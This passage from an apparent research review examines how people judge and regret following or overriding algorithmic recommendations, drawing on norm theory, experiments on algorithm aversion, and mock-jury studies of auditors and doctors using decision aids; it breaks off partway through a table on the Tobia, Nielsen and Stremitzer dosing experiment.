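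For algorithms, the theory implies that a careful override could bring less regret than carelessly following the advice. Conformity could also reduce regret, because "any of my colleagues would have done the same" is a justification, if perhaps a weak one. The risk the algorithm predicts matters too, since a discharge is harder to defend at a 50% risk than at 1.2%. To separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of the risk, an experimenter would have to keep the algorithm's accuracy and the examination findings the same and vary how carefully the doctor weighed them.

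### When following is the exception

So far, every explanation has made overriding the more dangerous choice for the doctor. Two others point the other way.

A doctor may see their own judgment as the default and the algorithm as interference. Suppose Follett's examination had suggested keeping the patient in, but Follett had deferred to the algorithm. After the collapse, Follett could think "If only I had trusted my own examination" as easily as Overton could imagine an alternative. Some experiments on people's own regret support this account. It doesn't apply to the original example, in which Follett agreed with the algorithm. An experiment's story therefore has to state what the doctor thought before seeing the recommendation, or readers may make different assumptions about it.

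Observers may also think that a doctor who follows an algorithm has given up the duty to decide, and survey experiments about judges show signs of this. The objection is to how the doctor decided, so it could apply even if the doctor would have reached the same conclusion alone. Observers should then blame Follett more for accepting the recommendation with a click than for accepting it after examining the patient. Unlike the own-judgment account, this one mainly concerns blame. A doctor could feel comfortable deferring to a reliable tool even if colleagues consider it a failure of duty.

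The effects these two accounts predict could offset those predicted by the others. If some people blame Overton more for ignoring a warning and others blame Follett more for relying on a machine, the average ratings could be equal even though hardly anyone blames the doctors equally. A null result on average blame therefore cannot show that the recommendation had no effect.

### The advice-accuracy confound

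In the two-hospital example, Overton overrode advice that looks correct in light of the collapse, while Follett followed advice that was wrong. This *advice-accuracy confound* means that any difference in regret or blame could come from the choice to override, the quality of the advice, or both.

When there are only two options and the one not chosen would have prevented the harm, the recommendation must have been wrong if the professional followed it and right if they overrode it. Any scenario with this structure has the same problem, so doubling the number of participants or choosing a different profession will not fix it.

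In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska acknowledge a confound in their experiment. Their 212 participants imagined buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the ticket story, the adviser recommends waiting for a lower price. Participants told that they had followed the advice then read that the price rose from 542 to 778 Polish złoty. Those told that they had rejected it read that they bought at 778 and the price then fell to 542. The loss was the same, but the advice was wrong for those who followed it and right for those who rejected it.

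Average regret was almost identical after following the advice (about 4.03 on a five-point scale) and after rejecting it (about 4.00). This doesn't support the prediction that overriding causes more regret, but it isn't strong evidence against it. The two questions that made up the regret score correlated poorly with each other, and the results differed between stories. Rejecting the advice brought more regret than following it in the share story (4.33 against 4.02) and less in the jacket story (3.69 against 3.94). In the ticket and jacket stories, the advice was to wait, so the effect of rejecting it was mixed with the effect of acting, and people often regret actions more than inaction.

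Participants were far more willing to use the same source again after rejecting its advice (3.75) than after following it (1.95). The rejected advice had turned out to be right and the followed advice wrong, so this difference probably reflects the advice's accuracy rather than the decision to reject it. To remove this confound, Stachowicz and Idzikowska call for experiments in which both followed and rejected recommendations can turn out either correct or incorrect.

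With only two options, however, filling in the missing combinations creates another problem, because a doctor who follows correct advice or overrides incorrect advice usually gets a good result. The experimenter could stipulate that the patient collapses anyway, but then the other choice would not have saved him, so the doctor has much less to regret. Adding a third option can solve this problem.

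### Experiments that could separate the accounts

In a hypothetical case, doctors Follett and Overton both prescribe drug A when only drug C would have worked, and both patients deteriorate. Follett's algorithm had recommended A and Overton's had recommended B, so both recommendations were wrong. If people still judged Overton more harshly, the accuracy of the advice in this case could not be the reason.

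Ignoring a usually reliable algorithm may seem careless even when it is wrong, so a remaining gap would not prove that a norm was at work. The absence of a gap would not refute norm theory either. Thinking "if only I had followed the algorithm" is little comfort to Overton when drug B would have failed too, so the theory itself might predict a small difference.

Another approach is to state the algorithm's accuracy and vary only how often colleagues follow it. Participants might read that the flags are right half the time, and that either nine in ten or one in ten doctors at the hospital act on them. The gap between Overton and Follett should be larger when most doctors follow the flags if overriding causes regret because it is unusual, but the same in both cases if it causes regret because the doctor ignored evidence. Participants need the accuracy figure because they might otherwise assume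 that doctors follow an algorithm because it works. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), an experiment that varied the norms around AI, going against the norm increased regret. But relying on AI also brought more regret than relying on human advice, even though AI use was increasingly common.

Random advice would be the cleanest way to remove the recommendation's value as evidence. Suppose both doctors know that a software fault has made that morning's recommendations meaningless. Overton's screen shows "keep overnight", Follett's shows "discharge", and both discharge their patients for their own reasons. Neither has ignored any information, so if Overton still feels worse, seeing the alternative on the screen is probably the reason. This is plausible because the wording of the blackjack question in Kahneman's example affected the players' regret, even though it carried no information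 about the cards.

Researchers can also record participants' counterfactual thoughts by asking them to complete "If only…" before they rate anything. The order matters because, as Kahneman and Miller point out, a question about punishment draws attention to the person who did the harm. The answers would also need careful coding, because "If only Overton had kept him in" fits nearly every account. "If only Overton had done what everyone there does" points to an unusual choice, "If only Overton had taken the warning seriously" to evidence, and "If only Overton had checked again" to justification. Since knowledge alone can produce more controllable alternatives, as the lawnmower experiment showed, these answers are most useful when combined with random advice or a varied rate of following.

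In most of these experiments, each participant should read about only one doctor, because colleagues and jurors usually judge a single case and a comparison can change the judgment. Kahneman and Miller cite a study by the psychologist Paul Slovic in which people rated how attractive a bet was on a 20-point scale. A 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 got an average rating of 9.4. When a different group rated the same bet with an added 29 in 36 chance of losing five cents, the average was 14.4. Anyone who saw the two bets together would notice that the second was worse. Similarly, an experiment that presents Overton and Follett together may show what people think of the difference between them, but not how they would judge either doctor alone.

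The accounts make the following predictions about a bad outcome. More than one could be true at once.

| Account | Who fares worse | If more colleagues follow, with accuracy fixed | If the doctor knows the advice is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding is unusual | The doctor who overrides | The gap grows | A gap only if following is still usual |
| The record holds a ready-made alternative | The doctor who overrides | No change | The gap remains |
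| The recommendation is evidence | The doctor who overrides | No change | No gap |
| People look for a justification | The doctor with weaker reasons | Overriding becomes slightly harder to justify | Overriding is easy to justify |
| The doctor's own judgment is the norm | The doctor who follows against it | Little change while own judgment remains the default | Following against it looks worse still |
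| Following gives up the duty to decide | The doctor who defers | Little change | Deferring looks worse still |

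## Experiments on whether using or heeding an algorithm becomes a norm

If doctors regret overriding an algorithm because doing so is unusual, they should regret it less in a hospital where few doctors follow the algorithm. Two research teams have tested a similar prediction. They told participants whether people in a given setting normally rely on an algorithm or on a human expert, then described someone who relied on one or the other and got a bad result. Both teams found more regret after the unusual choice, but the size of the effect differed greatly. In one study, it almost vanished when the unusual choice was to trust a human.

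### A misread blood test

Bogard (2022), in *Three Essays on Norms*, reports five experiments carried out with Suzanne Shu on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Bogard and Shu suspected that earlier researchers had mostly studied tasks, such as university admissions, where using an algorithm was also unusual, so people might have been reacting more to the unusual procedure than to the algorithm.

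In the first experiment, 1,168 Americans read about Smith, who had felt unwell for weeks. Smith's doctor suspected a rare blood condition and sent a sample to a laboratory, where either a doctor or an algorithm could analyze it. Some participants read that doctors nearly always analyzed these samples, and others read that an algorithm did. Smith then chose either the usual option or the unusual one. The test came back clear, but weeks later Smith fell ill and turned out to have the condition. Participants rated how much Smith would regret the choice, from 0 to 6.

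The researchers summarized the ratings with a simple model:

$$\text{regret} = \text{baseline} + 1.14\,U + 0.58\,A$$

$U$ is 1 if Smith chose the unusual reader, $A$ is 1 if Smith chose the algorithm, and each is 0 otherwise. When doctors usually read the tests, choosing the algorithm incurs both penalties, and participants expected 1.72 points more regret than if Smith had chosen the doctor. When algorithms usually read them, choosing the algorithm avoids the larger penalty, and participants expected 0.55 points less regret than if Smith had chosen the doctor. Norm theory can explain this reversal, but a general dislike of algorithms can't.

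The story gave participants another reason to expect regret. It described the usual reader's results as 99% accurate but gave no figure for the other reader. Anyone who chose the unusual reader was therefore giving up a known, excellent record for an unknown one, which is harder to justify regardless of what other patients do. The missing figure may account for some of the 1.14 points.

A repeat of the experiment with 548 participants gave weaker support. Choosing the unusual reader added 0.73 points of regret and choosing the algorithm added 0.80, so unusualness no longer had the larger effect. The reversal also disappeared. Where algorithms were usual, expected regret averaged 3.95 for choosing the algorithm and 3.87 for choosing the doctor (calculated from the regression in the thesis's appendix). Bogard and Shu call this a replication, but it replicated only the effect of unusualness.

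In the third experiment, Smith paid $10 to enter a football prediction pool with a $1,000 prize and lost. The 469 participants expected Smith to feel more regret after using an unusual forecasting method than after using the usual one (a difference of 0.76 points). When Smith had used the usual method, whether it was an algorithm or a human made little difference (0.19 points, *p* = 0.298). The effect of unusualness therefore doesn't seem to require a medical emergency or a large loss.

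### What people would choose for themselves

In the repeat of the blood test experiment, Bogard and Shu also asked participants which reader they would choose for a similar test of their own. Leaving out those who were undecided, the following shares chose the algorithm:

| | After reading about a doctor's mistake | After reading about an algorithm's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors usually read the test | 28% | 4% |
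| Algorithms usually read the test | About 75% | 44% |

The researchers counted a participant as penalizing a reader if the participant would switch to the other reader. An unusual reader increased switching by 44 percentage points, and an algorithm increased it by 24.

"Penalty" may be the wrong word, though. If everybody simply preferred the usual reader and ignored Smith's misfortune, everyone who had read about the unusual reader would count as switching, and nobody else would. Both this preference and a reaction to the misfortune seem to have affected the choices in the table. Reading about an algorithm's mistake instead of a doctor's lowered the share choosing the algorithm by 24 to 31 points, while changing which reader was usual shifted it by 40 points or more.

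Bogard and Shu then tested whether people avoid unusual readers because they anticipate regret. They used a mediation analysis to split the effect of an unusual reader on the wish to switch into a part that runs through expected regret and a part that doesn't. An unusual reader raised expected regret by 0.73 points, and each extra point of expected regret was associated with a 0.43-point stronger wish to switch. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.31, with a 99.9% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

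The total effect of unusualness on the wish to switch was 1.88 points, so regret accounts for about a sixth of it. That share is uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned the norm but not the regret. A participant who distrusted the unusual reader for some other reason might both expect Smith to regret the choice and avoid that reader themselves.

### Trying to rule out beliefs about accuracy

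Bogard and Shu recognized that participants might take "nearly everyone uses it" to mean "it works better". They ran their last two experiments partly to address this.

In one experiment, 390 people read about two travellers, each running late for a flight. One changed route on the advice of a cab driver and the other on the advice of Google Maps, and both missed their flights. Participants then said which source they would use in a similar situation, and afterwards which source people normally use. Those who rated Google Maps one point higher as the norm, on a seven-point scale, preferred it by 0.46 points more on average.

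Nobody had told these participants what the norm was, so no statement about it could have misled them about accuracy. But beliefs about the norm and beliefs about accuracy are still hard to separate, because someone who thinks most people use Google Maps probably also thinks it gives good directions. Participants may also have judged what was normal from the preference they had just stated.

The missed flights made little difference to which source participants preferred. After reading about them, 72.2% preferred Google Maps, compared with 71.4% in a separate group that had read nothing about either source failing. This is consistent with people choosing the source they already favored and not penalizing it for its mistake.

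The final experiment did more to control accuracy. Its 911 participants played recruiters for a professional baseball team. Each reviewed ten players' past statistics, saw a forecast of how well each player would do, and then learned how the player had done. The forecasts were identical for everyone, but half the participants thought they came from a talent scout and half from an algorithm.

Participants next read a short text, adapted from press articles, that presented either scouts or algorithms as the norm in baseball. They then chose whose future forecasts would determine their bonus, which was 10 cents for each forecast within five percentile points of the player's actual performance. The odds that they switched forecasters were about 6.6 times as high when the one they had watched was not the norm as when it was. After the norm was controlled for, participants slightly preferred the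 algorithm.

This is good evidence that norms affect choices even when money is at stake, and the forecasters' visible records cannot explain the result. However, each participant had seen only one forecaster's record. The article was the best clue to the other forecaster's accuracy, and participants could sensibly assume that professional teams use whichever method predicts better. The experiment also did not measure regret, the emotion that norm theory is about. The experiments that did measure regret controlled less well for beliefs about accuracy.

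### Asking an analyst or an AI tool

The second team, Jaroslaw Kornowicz, Maurice Pape and Kirsten Thommes, adapted this design to an office in *Would I regret being different?*. Their 245 British participants imagined that they were new at a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis. They could ask a senior analyst for help or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT, and they saw which of the two their manager, or their colleagues, usually did. The researchers then told them which option they had chosen and that the client had complained that the report lacked critical insights.

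Participants rated their regret on five questions, averaged into a score from 1 to 5. Departing from the office norm added 0.25 points, and using AI added 0.89. Whether the norm came from the manager or from colleagues made no reliable difference. In Bogard and Shu's first experiment, converted to a scale of the same length, the effects were 0.76 for unusualness and 0.39 for the algorithm, the opposite order.

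For the question of overriding, the separate results for the four combinations of norm and choice matter more than the average of 0.25. The next table compares them with those from the repeat of the blood test experiment. The scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Choice | Usual choice in that setting | Blood test, regret from 0 to 6 | Consulting firm, regret from 1 to 5 |
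|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 3.33 | 3.19 |
| Human | Algorithm or AI | 3.87 | 3.25 |
| Algorithm or AI | Human | 4.85 | 4.32 |
| Algorithm or AI | Algorithm or AI | 3.95 | 3.90 |

In offices where AI was the norm, people who went against the norm by asking the analyst reported less regret (3.25) than people who conformed by using AI (3.90). If conformity were the main protection against regret, the people who used AI would have reported less.

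That comparison changes both the adviser and whether the choice was normal. Comparing people who used the same adviser better isolates the effect of the norm. People who used AI felt 0.41 points more regret when their office normally asked the analyst than when it normally used AI. People who asked the analyst felt only 0.06 points more regret when their office normally used AI than when it normally asked the analyst. Nearly all of the norm effect therefore came from people who used AI in offices that normally asked the analyst.

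The 0.06 difference is the relevant one for overriding, because a doctor who overrides an algorithm is trusting human judgment where others may trust the machine. The equivalent difference in the blood test experiment was 0.55 points, or about 0.36 when converted to the consulting study's shorter scale. That is just inside a rough 95% confidence interval for the consulting result, which runs from −0.25 to 0.37. The studies therefore don't quite contradict each other on this point, although the consulting study provides no evidence that departing from an AI norm hurts.

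### Why the results differ

Kornowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found a smaller effect of norms than Bogard and Shu did. They measured regret with five questions instead of one, and a missed blood condition is more serious than a disappointed client. Seriousness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because unusualness also mattered in the football pool, which Smith had paid only $10 to enter.

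The accuracy figure is a more convincing explanation. In the blood test story, the usual reader was 99% accurate and the unusual reader's accuracy was unknown. Participants in the consulting study saw what their colleagues usually did but read nothing about how well it worked. If much of the regret in the blood test experiments came from giving up a reader with a known record, the effect should shrink when participants aren't told of one.

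The norms also differed in strength. "Nearly always" describes a settled procedure, while seeing a few people in one office use ChatGPT may show only that they like it. The researchers made the participant a newcomer because norms tend to matter more when people are unsure how to behave, but an AI norm still had almost no effect on those who asked the analyst.

Participants' views of the two options probably mattered too. When Kornowicz and colleagues asked about the reasons for the decision, participants who had consulted the analyst more often mentioned the quality of an expert's help. Those who had used AI more often mentioned that it was quick and easy, or that they had not wanted to bother anyone. Convenience does little to justify a choice that led to a bad report, so decision justification theory would predict more regret after using AI in either kind of office, and the researchers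 found this.

People can also put some of the blame on a human adviser. The participants who blamed the analyst were mainly those who had consulted the analyst in an office that normally used AI. They could say a senior colleague had let them down, while those who used ChatGPT had no such person to blame. Since regret involves self-blame, this might explain why departing from the AI norm added so little regret.

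If so, the result may not carry over to professionals who override an algorithm. Dr. Overton relied on a personal examination and had no senior colleague to share the blame. The football pool is closer to that situation, because Bogard and Shu describe the human forecaster as Smith rather than an outside expert. Regret rose when Smith departed from the usual method, but the estimate combines cases of abandoning an algorithm with cases of adopting one.

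### Choosing an adviser and overriding one

The main limitation of both studies is that they varied which adviser someone consulted, whereas overriding means receiving a recommendation and deciding against it. Smith never learns what the other reader would have concluded, and the new consultant never sees the report that the other source would have helped produce. Ten participants pointed out that no one could know whether that report would have been better.

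These designs avoid the advice-accuracy confound. The chosen adviser is always wrong and the other never gives an opinion, so nobody ignores a warning that comes true.

But the same feature removes much of what makes an override painful. Overton knows that the rejected recommendation was right, while Smith can only think "If only I had asked the other reader", without knowing whether it would have helped. Applying norm theory to algorithmic advice requires three links, and these studies test one of them, whether a norm affects regret. They don't show that an unfollowed recommendation makes a better alternative easier to imagine.

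A norm of using an algorithm also differs from a norm of heeding it. Every doctor in a hospital might read the algorithm's report before deciding, while half reject its recommendation. Skipping the report would be unusual there, but disagreeing with it would not. Neither team varied how often people accept the advice once they have it.

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, recruited online, who imagined being patients, gamblers or new employees. They had no professional training to weigh against the algorithm's advice and no past overrides, good or bad, to remember. An experienced radiologist may have a personal norm of trusting the scan over the software, and reading a sentence about colleagues might not change that. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how norms can affect feelings about algorithms in general than of how much a professional will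 regret an override.

### Whether a recommendation creates a norm by itself

In both studies, the researchers supplied the norm by describing what other people did. When a hospital first installs an algorithm, there may be no such behavior to describe. The recommendation could still work like a norm from the first day if people feel they ought to follow recommendations, or if it makes them think others favor the recommended option.

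In *Beyond social influence*, Arroyos-Calvera, Lohse and McDonald (2024) ran two online experiments with 1,280 participants, who made choices such as whether to take 100 for themselves and give another participant 40, or take 80 and give 55. The participants also chose between safer and riskier lotteries. Some saw a computer's recommendation based on what earlier participants had chosen. Others saw a recommendation that contained no information, and were told that the computer had picked it at random, with either option equally likely.

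Both kinds of recommendation typically moved choices by 5 to 10 percentage points in the tasks about sharing money, although recommending the selfish option often had no clear effect. In the lottery tasks, 91% of people chose the safer lottery without a recommendation, and recommending the riskier one reduced that share by 6 to 11 points. In all but one of the main comparisons, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effects of the random recommendations from those of the social ones.

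The two may not be equally strong, since a modest difference could have escaped notice. But the result shows that a recommendation can influence people without telling them anything about what others do or which option is better. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because only 8% of people given random recommendations in a follow-up experiment misunderstood where the recommendations came from.

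The follow-up, with 481 participants, tested whether the word "recommendation" mattered. The computer recommended a random option to some participants and highlighted one for others. Across all the tasks, participants were more likely to choose the selfish option or the riskier lottery when the computer had recommended it than when it had highlighted it. The word made no reliable difference for the fairer or safer options. Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues see this as partial support for a social norm of following recommendations. They also found partial support for two other explanations: people may use a recommendation to settle a choice they don't feel strongly about, or to shift responsibility for a selfish one.

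To measure norms more directly, the researchers asked 220 other participants how socially appropriate various choices were. They paid a bonus to some of those whose answers matched the most common one, to encourage people to report the general view instead of their own. Raters judged the selfish option less inappropriate when a computer had recommended it, and gave less credit for the fair option when the computer had recommended that. Whether the recommendation was social or random made little difference.

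By analogy, people might blame Dr. Follett less because Dr. Follett followed the algorithm's recommendation. People seem to hold someone less responsible for a choice that follows a recommendation, even a worthless one. However, the raters judged only people who had followed a recommendation or received none, so their answers don't show that an override looks worse than the same decision made without advice.

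In *Recommended to you*, Geber and Stahel (2026) tested whether a recommendation changes what people think others do or approve of. They showed 1,021 Swiss social media users a made-up post about digital immortality, the idea of using technology such as chatbots to interact with someone who has died. The post either had no label or was labelled as recommended by an online friend, by an algorithm, or by an algorithm because it was the most read.

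The labels had no detectable effect on how common or socially approved participants thought it was to discuss digital immortality (*p* = 0.898) or to consider it for themselves or their loved ones (*p* = 0.988). The type of recommendation explained at most about 0.2% of the variation in perceived norms. People who valued algorithms more highly did not respond differently. Even the "most read" label, which directly indicates other people's interest, made no difference.

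The study was large enough to detect small effects, but its labels were weak. When asked afterwards how far they agreed that an algorithm had recommended the post, participants in the algorithm group averaged only 3.90 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.24 in the group that saw no label. Reading a post is also very different from discussing its subject with friends, let alone arranging a digital afterlife. A recommendation to read something may be poor evidence of whether people act on it.

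Advice can change perceived norms. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), participants received advice without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it. AI-written advice that promoted dishonesty raised their ratings of how common dishonesty was (from 66.0 to 75.1) and how acceptable it was (from 24.7 to 33.7). AI-written advice that promoted honesty had no reliable effect on either rating. Because participants did not know the source, the change must have come from the content of the advice and not from any special standing of algorithms.

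A risk score on a hospital screen is more like a short label than written persuasion. It might still change what doctors think their colleagues expect, especially if the hospital asks them to explain each override. In that case, though, the hospital's rule would be creating at least part of the norm.

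## Mock-jury experiments on auditors and treating physicians

In the experiments on using an algorithm, Smith and the new consultant never learned what the other adviser would have recommended. A court usually does, because the records show both what the algorithm recommended and what the professional did. Jurors also read those records knowing that something went wrong. Researchers have simulated such cases since the early 1990s, first with auditors as defendants and later with doctors. The participants judge somebody else, so their answers are evidence about blame and liability, not regret.

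### Audit firms that set their own standard

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts are accurate. If the auditor misses a serious error or a fraud, investors who lose money may sue. By the early 1990s, some audit firms were giving their staff more *decision aids*, such as checklists, formulas and programs that turn facts about a client into a recommendation. The firms hoped the aids would give them a standard they could defend in court.

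Plaintiffs could use an audit firm's internal guidance as a standard against it. In *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993) asked 82 American judges to assess claims against an audit firm, and the judges did rely on that guidance.

Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995), in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, tested what happens when auditors depart from a decision aid. They suspected that judges would treat an aid as a sign of how auditors ought to behave. If so, judges should be more lenient towards a firm that fully used its aid than towards one without an aid, and harsher towards a firm that only partly used its aid.

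Only the second prediction held. Full use of the aid did not reduce liability when the aid failed to find the error, but incomplete use increased it. These judges seem to have treated full use as a minimum requirement.

That looks like an injunctive norm, and it came from the firm itself. But using an aid incompletely differs from overriding it. An auditor who skips half a checklist may look careless, whereas Dr. Overton read the whole recommendation and disagreed with it.

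### Whether the aid deserved trust

Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave actual jurors a hypothetical lawsuit over a failed audit. They varied how reliable the decision aid was and whether the auditor followed it, overrode it or did not use one. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who overrode it more responsible than one who had not used an aid, and an auditor who followed it less responsible, even though its recommendation had turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference to their judgments.

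The jurors apparently cared whether the aid had deserved trust before anyone knew the outcome, as they should if they treated its recommendation as evidence. An auditor who overrides an aid and then misses an error has usually rejected correct advice, whether the aid has a good record or a poor one. If jurors punished anyone who ignored a warning that came true, they would also have punished the auditor who overrode the unreliable aid. The same is true if they blamed an auditor because the file contained a ready-made alternative, since both files contained one.

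Norm theory can also explain the result, but only if jurors assume that auditors normally follow reliable aids and ignore unreliable ones, which is plausible.

The role of reliability may also depend on the profession. Rufus, in *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, gave 226 qualified jurors a hypothetical lawsuit against a tax practitioner. Following the aid reduced liability and overriding it increased liability, regardless of how reliable the aid was. This is harder to reconcile with jurors weighing the recommendation as evidence. They may see tax preparation as following rules, so that departing from the aid looks wrong however good it is, or they may have reacted to the aid being right in this case. With one experiment on each side, it is too early to conclude that reliability determines how following or overriding an aid affects liability.

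More recent audit experiments involve AI but don't test what happens when auditors override it. In *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* (2022), jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when AI had performed a procedure than when humans had, especially if the task was complex. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, Libby and Witz (2024) found that jurors gave less weight to signs that an audit firm was too close to its client when AI had done the work, because AI helped the firm seem objective. Jurors may therefore distrust AI in one respect and consider it impartial in another, so we can't safely assume that they see following it as the proper course.

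### Risks that auditors wrote down themselves

In *Can Identifying and Investigating Fraud Risks Increase Auditors' Liability* (Reffett, 2007), the auditors brainstorm ways the client might commit fraud, and later fail to detect a fraud. Reffett used norm theory, along with a theory about how people explain behaviour, to predict that jurors would be harsher if the auditors had thought of this particular fraud beforehand, and harsher still if they had looked for it and missed it. Thinking of the fraud and looking for it could each make a verdict against the firm more likely, but only under certain conditions.

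In a follow-up, *The Relative Effects of Identifying Versus Investigating Fraud Risks* (Reffett, 2014), identifying a fraud risk and investigating it were each enough to make auditors seem more negligent. Although a careful auditor should investigate risks, doing so counted against auditors when evaluators judged a single case. When the same evaluators later compared different levels of investigation side by side, they were less likely to hold auditors liable if the auditors had investigated.

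These cases involve no algorithm. The auditors' own note about a fraud risk shows that somebody had the right answer, as the algorithm's warning does in Overton's record.

Joe, Luippold and Sanderson (2018) came closer to testing normality itself in *How Following Regulatory Guidance Can Increase Auditors' Litigation Risk Exposure*. The American audit regulator encourages auditors to rely on a client's own internal audit staff when the client has many locations. In the experiment, people eligible for jury service judged auditors who had or had not relied on internal audit staff, at a company with either one location or several. The audit had missed a misstatement, and shareholders had lost heavily.

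Jurors considered auditors more negligent if they had relied on the client's staff, as the regulator recommends, but only when the company had several locations rather than one. The case materials gave the same low risk of misstatement for both companies, and a panel of senior audit professionals agreed that the risks were equivalent. Jurors still thought a misstatement was more likely at the company with more locations. (People make a similar mistake when they can win a prize by drawing a red bean. Many would rather draw from a bowl with 9 red beans in 100 than from one with 1 in 10.) Because jurors thought this company's audit was riskier, they also thought it less normal to leave work to the client's staff.

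If this carries over to medicine, an official instruction to follow an algorithm might not make following it seem normal to a jury. The evidence that abnormality caused the blame is weaker. In Joe and colleagues' statistical analysis, perceived risk affected jurors' beliefs about "normal, prudent behavior", and the two together accounted for the verdicts. But a juror who thinks an auditor took a needless risk can call that negligent without thinking about what auditors normally do.

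### Doctors who heed or defy a diagnostic aid

People often expect doctors, unlike auditors, to rely on personal skill. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments with students, patients in a clinic's waiting room and medical students. All three groups rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability. In three of the experiments, telling some participants that the aid came from a prestigious medical centre did not restore the doctor's rating. If using an aid at all makes a doctor look less able, following its advice is not clearly the default choice.

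Lower regard for a doctor's skill need not mean more blame when something goes wrong, however. In the first study in *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), 59 undergraduates read about a doctor who made either a correct or an incorrect diagnosis. If the doctor had used an aid, participants judged the doctor less favorably after a good outcome and less harshly after a bad one. They seem to have given the aid a share of both the credit and the fault.

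In Pezzo and Pezzo's second experiment, 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates judged a doctor in cases that all ended badly. The doctor either agreed with a decision aid, followed it against their own opinion, overrode it to follow their own opinion, or had no aid. Participants found the doctor less at fault for agreeing with the aid or following it than for having no aid. They faulted a doctor who overrode the aid about as much as one who had none.

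Compared with a doctor who had no aid, participants judged a doctor who followed the aid more leniently and a doctor who defied it no more harshly. Without that comparison, the result would look like a penalty for defying the aid. When the aid was reliable, Lowe and colleagues' jurors were both more lenient when it was followed and harsher when it was defied. Anderson and colleagues' judges were harsher when the aid was defied but not more lenient when it was followed.

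Participants were lenient toward the doctor who followed the aid against their own opinion. If they had seen a doctor's own judgment as the proper default, or deferring to a machine as a failure of duty, they should have blamed this doctor more. The medical students were less harsh than the undergraduates overall and accurately predicted how laypeople would respond, so doctors may have a fair idea of how an override will look to outsiders.

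Arkes, Shaffer and Medow then ran a more realistic experiment. They produced a DVD of a malpractice trial about possible appendicitis and sent it to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service, 655 of whom returned usable answers. In some versions, the doctor had used the Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms and test results. The patient scored either 7, which made appendicitis probable, or 4, which did not. The doctor's decision about whether to operate either matched the score or went against it, and every version had the same bad outcome.

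In the versions without the decision aid, the patient had the same symptoms and the doctor made the same decisions, which separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the facts behind it. Deciding against a patient's symptoms is poor medicine with or without a score. If jurors judge such a decision equally harshly with and without the aid, they are reacting to the symptoms, and the recommendation has no additional effect.

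Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) reported in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* that jurors sided with the doctor more often when the decision fitted the symptoms, but that the use of an aid had no influence on whether they thought the doctor had met the standard of care. An earlier conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), had reported that jurors were more likely to decide against a doctor who used the aid, got a high score and ignored it. The later journal article deserves more weight, but the discrepancy makes its null result less secure.

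The two reports agree about punishment. The 249 of 655 jurors who had decided against the doctor also rated how severely the doctor deserved to be punished, and they were harsher towards doctors who had defied the aid. An explicit recommendation may therefore make people angrier about a poor decision without changing whether they call it negligent. But these jurors were not a random group. People who condemn a doctor for following an aid probably have different reasons from those who condemn a doctor for defying one, which could account for part of the difference.

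### A standard or nonstandard dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), the best-known experiment on treatment advice, adds a second norm. A doctor who rejects a recommendation may be departing from the algorithm's advice, from ordinary medical practice, or from both, and the experiment examined which of these matters to jurors.

The experiment's scenarios come from the legal scholars W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen, who argued in 2019 that the law gives doctors a reason to stay with standard care whatever an AI system recommends. In each scenario, a doctor treats a patient with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely uses an AI system to recommend a dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the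 recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient.

About 2,000 American adults each read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. Tobia and colleagues then excluded 693 people who failed comprehension questions about the story and 11 others, leaving 1,356.

The exclusions were uneven. Of the remaining participants, 401 had read about a doctor accepting standard advice and 284 about a doctor rejecting nonstandard advice. If the groups started out about equal, the first lost roughly 22% of its members and the second about 45%. This could have distorted the comparison, since the people left in the second group were probably more attentive than those left in the first. But the results were much the same when Tobia and colleagues included everyone.

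When the AI recommended standard care, the doctor received an average rating of 5.77 for accepting the advice and 3.87 for rejecting it, a large difference ($d$ = 1.14). When it recommended nonstandard care, the ratings were 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting ($d$ = 0.31). Accepting the advice helped the doctor in both cases, but far more when the advice was standard. Only the doctor who rejected advice to give standard care had an average rating below the midpoint of the scale.

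### Counting departures from two norms

Those four averages make more sense after counting how many of two norms, giving standard care and following the AI, each doctor departed from. The doctor who accepts standard advice departs from neither, and the doctor who rejects it and gives a nonstandard treatment departs from both. The other two depart from one each, because accepting nonstandard advice means giving up standard care and rejecting it means going against the AI.

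The following table compares the actual ratings with what four simple rules would predict, each fitted as closely as possible to the averages. (The calculations use the published averages and give the four groups equal weight.)

| What the doctor did | Departs from | Actual rating | Only standard care matters | Only the AI's advice matters | Both matter equally | Both matter, with separate weights |
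|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | Neither | 5.77 | 5.16 | 5.43 | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | Standard care | 5.09 | 4.48 | 5.43 | 4.82 | 5.09 |
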